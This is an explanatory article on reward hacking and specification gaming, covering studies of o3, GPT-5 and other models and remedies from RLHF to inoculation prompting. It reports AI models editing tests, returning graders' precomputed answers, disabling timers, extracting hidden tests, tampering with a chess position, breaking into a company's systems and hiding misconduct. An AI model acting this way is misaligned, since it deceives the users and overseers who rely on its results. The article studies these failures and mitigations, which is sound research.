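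Other automatic graders have similar faults. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality, using a second model to score its answers. The second model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures, so the first learned to bring up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then used some of the first model's answers to train newer models, which picked up the same habit.

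Most of the measurements below come from tests of finished models, which receive no reward for a high score. A model that games such a test probably learned the habit in training.

### What METR found in o3

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI testing organisation METR, focuses on OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed. It also disabled a step the grader needed to measure the running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

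METR found gaming in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the grader in every run. METR suggests that gaming may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

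These counts are probably too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs, then checked the likely cases by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of a different model, both methods found the same two cases, but the flagging model found two more and the score search found a different one. Both methods could easily have missed others.

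METR also tested several additions to the prompt on one task. It ran o3 20 times with each addition and recorded how often the model's first response included a plan to game the grader.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the grader |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
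| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, the differences could easily be due to chance. But o3 still planned to game the grader in most runs after being explicitly asked not to, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the behavior.

People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in a similar way. The comparison is slightly biased in people's favor, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few cheated in these ways.

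### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell a clever solution from an exploit. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. They took 349 repairs to real software and 103 difficult programming puzzles and made two versions of each. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other keeps the original test and adds a second that requires a different answer to the same question.

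The main instructions told the models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 54 percent of the software repairs with contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including programs that counted how many times a test had called them and gave a different answer the second time.

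The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the contradictory puzzles with the loosest wording and 1 percent with the strictest. The loosest wording told models to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated to pass them was arguably obeying. But GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85 percent of the time under a second version that left out that request. The strictest wording reduced o3's rate only to 33 percent, and on the software repairs it reduced GPT-5's only from 66 to 54 percent.

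Models also cheated less when they could end the task by asking for human help. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory repairs fell from 54 to 9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This suggests that GPT-5 often cheated because the test setup kept prompting it to retry something it couldn't do honestly.

Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy problems than on impossible versions of hard ones. No honest solution could pass either kind, so difficulty could only affect how easily a model found a way to cheat, and even cheating may require understanding a lot of code.

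Some cases may have been honest mistakes. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 gave an outdated setting priority over its replacement, which passed the test but contradicted the task. It justified this as keeping the software compatible with older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

### Does reinforcement learning make models game more?

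Answering this question requires comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this with four pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning, on material that included mathematics and programming problems.

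The comparison used eight settings, several of which didn't involve programming. In one, a customer service model had to give every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a model had to complete several tasks described in separate files, but one file was empty. The model gamed this setting if it made up an answer that the automatic check would accept and didn't mention that the instructions were missing.

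The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent (1.3 to 2.7 times as often). The average increase was 301 percent in the programming settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the idea that models carry over habits from the kinds of tasks they trained on.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. In three pairs, the second model had also learned to reason at length before answering, which could have separately affected its behaviour. The fourth pair is a better comparison in this respect because both models reasoned this way, and it had the smallest increase, 32 percent. However, its training also included a method based on comparing better and worse answers.

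Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether the models had been rewarded for exploits during training or had learned a general way of reasoning that led to them. They report some evidence for the first explanation. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that worked only for the particular cases in a test, at least partly because training had rewarded such code.

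### A measurement that depends on how one counts cheating

Gaming can make it very hard to measure what a model can do. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its early submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests.

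METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the rule matters so much, suppose the model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It completes three as intended, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30 percent, so its horizon is shorter than the length of these tasks. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 70 percent and its horizon is longer. If the evaluator leaves out the four tasks the model cheated on, the model succeeds on half of the remaining six, so its horizon equals their length.

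Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting every exploit as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting exploits as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours also extrapolates far beyond them.

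METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those test results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Gaming outside controlled tests

Rogero collects several findings from 2026 about more realistic work. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This counts as gaming because the problems were supposed to measure whether a model could solve them, although finding an existing fix is often sensible in everyday programming.

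The research group Transluce searched records of people using programming assistants for cases where the model exaggerated its success or weakened the checks on its work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. This is more worrying than the Cursor result, because a user who believes that a program works may rely on it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

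### The chess players that changed the game

A chess experiment is probably the closest counterpart to a racing agent that wins by means other than driving. In early 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any of them or any human. The models could run commands on the computer running the game. TIME reported the results.

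OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent of trials. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. The other five models, including OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini, did not try without hints from the researchers. In one game, while losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position to give itself a decisive advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

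The model did not slow Stockfish down or prevent it from making good moves, so this is not quite obstruction. It is closer to the noughts-and-crosses program that won by making its opponents crash, because in both cases the opponent lost for reasons unrelated to how well the winner played. Changing the stored position also resembles tampering, since the result of the game depended on that position.

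The researchers suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning had made the models more persistent in looking for a way to win. That is plausible, but OpenAI had also trained o1 and o3-mini to reason, and neither interfered. The researchers suspect this was because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. o1-preview also interfered less often after some early trials, possibly for the same reason, so they excluded those trials. Heavy demand for R1 limited how long it could think, so its measured rate of interference may be too low.

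There is good reason to question the prompt, which asked the models to win when they could not do so by playing chess, gave them access to the computer's files, and did not forbid them to change those files. Editing a chess position isn't always cheating. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should. A model could reasonably have taken the task as a puzzle whose point was to find another way to win.

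On the other hand, the rules of chess are well known, and most of the models didn't interfere with the game under the same instructions. That doesn't prove that they considered interference wrong, because some may never have thought of it. But o1-preview's remark about winning fairly suggests that it distinguished winning from playing by the rules.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a Chess.com article, describes a version of the prompt that told the models Stockfish was exceptionally strong and "immune to confusion". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost never cheated before, but with this prompt they cheated more than two-thirds of the time. The article calls this entrapment. The added words made it clearer that ordinary play was hopeless, though they did not tell the models to cheat.

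The 37 percent figure therefore applies to one version of o1-preview in one unusual situation, and is a poor guide to how often the model would cheat elsewhere. METR's tests of o3 are better evidence that a model will ignore what a user wants, because METR explicitly asked o3 not to cheat in some of the prompts.

### Does gaming lead to other misconduct?

A language model uses the same network for many kinds of work, so a habit it learns from a badly designed test could affect its behaviour elsewhere. A boat-racing agent that learns to circle in a lagoon is unlikely to become worse in other ways, because it can't do much else.

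Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to exploit their graders during reinforcement learning became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored them and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations could have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

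Researchers don't fully understand why the behaviour spreads. A language model may already associate cheating with other kinds of dishonesty because people write about them together, so training that strengthens one may strengthen the others. The problem was smaller when the training instructions described exploiting the grader as acceptable, which fits this explanation.

Zhong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment from 2024 in which models trained on simple tasks with exploitable graders went on to exploit more complex ones. Some even engaged in reward tampering, changing their own reward function and training code, and tried to avoid detection. In this experiment at least, learning to game simple tasks led some models to more serious misconduct.

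### What the models know that the boat did not

METR contrasts its findings with CoastRunners. The boat's agent had no general knowledge of what the objects on the screen represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. After o3 had planned to take the grader's own answer in the graphics processor task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

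On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted, so it didn't always recognise the problem. Its answers also came afterwards, so they can show that it was able to recognise the user's likely objection, but not whether it considered that objection when it chose the plan.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what they considered. Rogero cites a 2026 study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. He also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 learned that a grader's criteria differed from what a user wanted. It strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. The experiment is stronger evidence than the boat could provide that a system may come to pursue the grader's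 approval, though the researchers constructed the situation.

Language models understand instructions, so their developers can tell them not to cheat. OpenAI could have taught the boat to finish the race only by changing its reward or showing it examples. Telling GPT-5 to stop when it found a faulty test nearly eliminated its cheating on the programming puzzles, but asking o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in METR's task.

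Understanding what people want may also help a model hide its gaming. In 2025, METR found o3's exploits fairly easy to detect because the model openly described them. In its 2026 post on Sol, METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable tendencies. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct.

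## What prevents it, and what does prevention cost?

Designers can make specification gaming much rarer, but every remedy requires something they may not have, such as foresight, human time, a policy that already behaves well, or control over training. In 2016, OpenAI suggested three ways to stop agents like its boat from going round in circles. The agent could copy people, people could judge its behaviour, or it could infer a sensible reward from many similar games. Researchers have since worked extensively on the first two and found new ways for each to go wrong.

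### Copying people

An agent that copied people would try to finish a boat race, because most people would, and nobody would have to write a reward function. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested imitation on nine games with recordings of an expert game tester. Agents that only imitated the expert did badly in most of the games. In seven games, an agent did better if it started from the recordings and then learned from judgements of its own play.

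Recordings of expert play helped most in games where random play rarely finds any reward. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without them made no progress. In the driving game Enduro, the recordings lowered scores because the expert averaged only 641 points. An agent that learned from judgements alone reached about 1,600 points, while one that also learned from the recordings reached about 1,200.

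Circling scored more than a perfect race, so recordings of expert play would have prevented it only if they had kept influencing the agent throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues used their recordings until the end of training, and penalised their agent for valuing other actions as highly as the expert's.

### Fitting a reward to human judgements

A person can't watch an agent for the thousands of hours that training may take. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, a *reward model*, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer.

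As the agent plays, the software picks out pairs of one- to two-second clips. A person marks the better clip in each pair, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The software adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far, and the agent trains on the rewards the model predicts. The next clips come from the agent's new behaviour.

The reward model gives every moment a number, and the numbers in a clip add up to a total. If two clips have totals *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

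exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

If the model gives 2 points to a clip of a boat racing and 1 point to a clip of a boat circling, it predicts a 73 percent chance that the person prefers racing. Fitting the model minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the person made. This is 0.31 if the person chooses racing and 1.31 if the person chooses circling, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, to keep a careless click from having too much influence.

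When an agent learns its reward from people's comparisons of its behaviour, the designers only have to recognise a problem such as the boat circling in the lagoon, not foresee it. This can be cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 comparisons taught a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

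Human judgements can also train an agent to pursue a different goal from the one a game's score rewards. An agent in Enduro learned from about 1,300 human comparisons to stay level with other cars for much of the episode, although the game rewards passing them.

Short clips may not have revealed that the boat was circling. In a two-second clip, a boat speeding towards a target looks much the same whether it is racing or circling, and the contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip. In 2016 OpenAI proposed judging whole episodes, which would have made the circling obvious. Longer clips take longer to watch, though, and Christiano and colleagues found them more useful per clip but less useful per frame for training the reward model.

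### Fooling the judge

A reward model is still a proxy, since it predicts what people approve of, and people can approve of the wrong thing. For example, a robot hand trained on human judgements learned to hover between a ball and the camera. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a paper on such failures, explains that the evaluator saw the scene from one angle and couldn't tell whether the hand had grasped the ball or only moved in front of it. After someone noticed this, OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

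Human judges can reward the wrong behavior even when they see everything the agent does. In Pong and Breakout, the person who compared clips for Ibarz and colleagues cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalized the agent for dying, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

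The reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that no person has judged. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found behaviour that the frozen model greatly overvalued, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues also had problems in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless, repetitive rallies.

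Continued human judging fixes much of this gaming, because an exploit soon appears in the clips and people can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when the reward model was frozen. But somebody has to be available until training ends. The study's full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at 750 an hour, and the judges labelled new clips about every six hours.

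Most of these experiments, however, used a program that read the true game score in place of a person. Fatigue and misleading camera angles don't cause errors in such a program. People made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, and their judgements led to clearly worse play in three of the nine games. The evidence that continued judging works is therefore strongest when a program can read the true score, and designers rarely have such a program.

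### How far can an agent push a learned reward?

Developers later used the same method to train language models, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* says that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were trained with variants of it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long a model can be trained against a fixed reward model before its answers get worse. They used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old.

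Human judgements would have been too expensive for this, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) instead, which they called the gold model. They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those judgements. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score from the smaller model kept rising.

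They described the curve in terms of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choices of words have moved from the original model's. For reinforcement learning, the gold score was approximately

*d*(α − β log *d*),

where α reflects the early gains and β the damage from going too far. They also tested a simpler method, *best-of-n*, which writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its gold score was approximately *d*(α − β*d*). This formula puts the peak halfway to the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared. The formula for reinforcement learning puts it at about 37 percent of the way.

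Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model did not go wrong sooner than a smaller one, which differs from what Pan and colleagues found with traffic and other simulations. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this isn't strong evidence against a general trend.

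Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep a model close to its original version. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Stopping early works well if developers know when the gold score peaks, but the proxy score does not show this.

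Some newer methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons. Such a law would be especially useful to a developer who pays for each comparison.

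### Working out what the designers meant

OpenAI's third suggestion was to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, though it had doubts about this. An agent might learn from racing games that finishing matters, but it might also learn that it loses only a few points for leaving the road, and apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous. OpenAI also warned that a neural network used for this could give high rewards to situations that match no sensible goal, and something very similar happened with the frozen reward models.

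Language models can supply similar general knowledge from text, although GPT-4o often weighted its Gran Turismo rewards badly without a person's comments.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about the reward they intended, and interprets it in light of the environment they had in mind. The designers don't have to be able to state their true goal. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), describes the designer as knowing it "implicitly".

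The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they would like in the training environment. The probability that they write a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β here represents how good they are at designing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. It can approximate this by pretending that the designers had demonstrated the behaviour that their reward produces in training.

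The invented boat race shows how this could help. Suppose the designers pictured only a course without a lagoon, where collecting 250 points means driving the whole race, and wrote a reward for points. The agent can't infer whether they care about points or about finishing, because both goals lead to the same behaviour on that course. Let a full race be worth 1 under either goal.

The agent then meets a course with a lagoon, where it could circle for 120 seconds and collect 600 points. Circling is worth 2.4 if the designers want points and 0 if they want a finish. The average is 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would still circle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their agent plan for the worst case among the likely goals. The worst case is 0 for circling and 1 for racing, so their agent races.

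Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps where a robot had to reach a target and stay off grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used the method mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but one registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. The researchers compare the two sensors to points and winning in the boat race.

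The comparison depends on the lagoon being new, but the lagoon was part of the CoastRunners game that OpenAI trained on. An agent that believed the designers had chosen the score with the whole game in mind would take circling as evidence of what they wanted. The method needs an accurate account of what the designers considered, and OpenAI's mistake was that it had not considered the lagoon.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Their method also needs a set of possible goals that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is hard in a complicated environment. They suggest that the agent could ask the designers when it is unsure, though that again takes human time.

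### Staying close to a policy that already works

A less ambitious approach lets the agent improve on familiar behaviour without going too far from it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a *reference policy*, the behaviour designers had in mind when they chose the reward. For traffic, this could be ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it is correlated with the true reward in the situations that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

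This definition is much less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which almost every proxy is hackable. It allows a proxy to be very wrong in states the reference policy never reaches. But whether a behavior counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. If the reference boat completes only 5 percent of the course, as a beginner might, a boat that completes 10 percent and then circles isn't hacking.

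Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, and *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. χ² (chi-squared) is the average of a ratio, minus 1. The ratio is how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there, divided by how often the reference policy does, and the average is taken over what the new policy does.

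Suppose the reference boat spends 1 percent of its time in the lagoon, *r* is 0.8, and a new policy differs only in how much time it spends there. If the new policy spends 2 percent of its time in the lagoon, the term after the minus sign is about 0.06. If it spends half its time there, the term is about 2.95, so the proxy reward has to rise by nearly three standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If the reference boat never enters the lagoon, the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement for a policy that does.

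The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise changes in the situations the agent reaches, because small changes in action can add up. In their diabetes simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Similarly, one different turn at the mouth of the lagoon could take a boat out of the race. The researchers can't calculate this penalty directly, so they train another neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output as an estimate.

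They tested the penalty in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues, but the diabetes task was changed to reward low insulin costs, with the patient's health as the true goal. This change makes the gaming easier to condemn. The fourth environment trained a chatbot on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot had to water tomatoes but also earned reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looked watered. The table gives the true reward in each environment, and higher values are better.

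| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
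| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, agents trained with it improved about 85 percent as much as agents trained on the true reward. The chatbot result is less impressive because the difference between the new penalty and the KL penalty is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers did not train the chatbot on its "true" reward because they had found that an agent could hack that too.

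A poor reference policy limits how much the penalty helps. In the pandemic task, the penalty achieved only 11 percent of the possible improvement, and the best variant the researchers tried achieved 21 percent. Good pandemic policies were probably very different from the reference, and the penalty discourages unfamiliar policies whether they are good or bad. In Go, it would discourage a surprising move like AlphaGo's move 37.

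The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward has to guess the strength. The theorem gives a strength based on *r*, but *r* also depends on the true reward. The new penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the usual one, though, so a rough guess may often be good enough.

Laidlaw (2025) opens *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk about this work, with the boat, which he says collects points by repeatedly crashing into the wall. This is another retelling that wrongly presents the crashes as the source of the score.

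### Asking for the cheat during training

Because language models can follow instructions, a developer can reduce learned cheating by requesting it in the training prompts. Suppose the developer has thousands of programming examples whose solutions cheat their tests, and has no practical way to replace them. Ordinary training on these examples teaches a model to cheat whenever somebody asks for code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction to each training prompt, asking for code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs. The cheating solution then does what the prompt asks, so the model is less likely to learn to cheat when nobody requests it. The developer omits the instruction when deploying the model.

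A 7-billion-parameter model was trained entirely on cheating solutions. With each of the four instructions tested, it cheated less and solved more problems correctly than it did after ordinary training. With two of them, it did better than it had before training on these examples. Apparently the model could still learn useful things from the cheating solutions, such as how to write valid code. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt.

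The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, but it was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better against flattery than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so instructions couldn't be chosen this way. Training with these instructions on online replies that didn't show the bad behaviour made one model worse at following instructions.

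Wichers and colleagues trained their models to copy fixed examples and left reinforcement learning to later work. *Countdown-Code* reports that, in its own test environment, two models cheated almost every time while the training prompt hinted at the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint.

However, an inoculated model can still misbehave under some prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The training included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". An earlier study had found that this instruction reduced the wider misbehaviour in standard tests, but the inoculated model still misbehaved under several other prompts, including a harmless one about matching the tone of a post. A developer who ran only the standard tests could overestimate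 how well the remedy had worked.

Other ways to change what a model learns from a flawed reward are less well tested. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on synthetic documents did not protect it from the wider misbehaviour that can follow reward hacking. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples with descriptions of how the model's work will be evaluated, in the hope that the model will behave better when the label describes stricter evaluation. Its two experiments are deliberately small. *IR³* (2026) proposes to infer the reward a trained model seems to optimise, separate the part that favours exploits, and retrain the model with that part removed or penalised. One version automatically increases the penalty when exploits become too common. This could save developers from listing every exploit in advance, but the method must still correctly identify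 which part of the reward favours exploits.

### Choosing between them

The best remedy depends on what the designers already have. The boat is a useful test because its flaw is so simple.

| Remedy | What the designers need | What it would do for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Better reward or added penalties | Foresight | A finishing bonus works if it is large enough |
| Demonstrations | People who can do the task well | It races, but perhaps no better than they do |
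| Human comparisons during training | Judges until training ends | It stops circling if the clips are long enough to show the circle |
| Inverse reward design | An accurate record of what they considered | It races only if they had not considered the lagoon |
| Staying close to a reference policy | A policy that already races | It stays on the course but may miss a better route |
| Inoculation prompting | Access to training and a description of the exploit | Nothing, since it cannot read instructions |

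The boat's loophole seems easy to fix now because somebody has already seen it. Predicting loopholes in advance is much less reliable. Sony's engineers knew that their racing agent might hit other cars, but it still found kinds of contact that their rules for assigning blame did not cover. Potential-based shaping prevents one well-understood kind of loophole, but only in the extra rewards that designers add. League training exposes an agent to more kinds of opponents but does not correct the reward it gets for beating them.

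Designers can also combine remedies so that each covers a weakness in another. For example, they could copy human racers to get a reference policy, penalise the agent for straying far from it, and ask people to compare clips whenever the agent does something unfamiliar. Those people would then spend their time on the behaviour for which the reward is most likely to be wrong. If they approved of a new route, the designers could add it to the reference policy so that the agent would no longer be penalised for taking it.

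All of these remedies act on training, so people who only use a finished language model cannot apply them. These users can write stricter tests, hide some of those tests from the model, and ask it to stop when a task seems impossible, though that request worked much better on GPT-5 than on o3.
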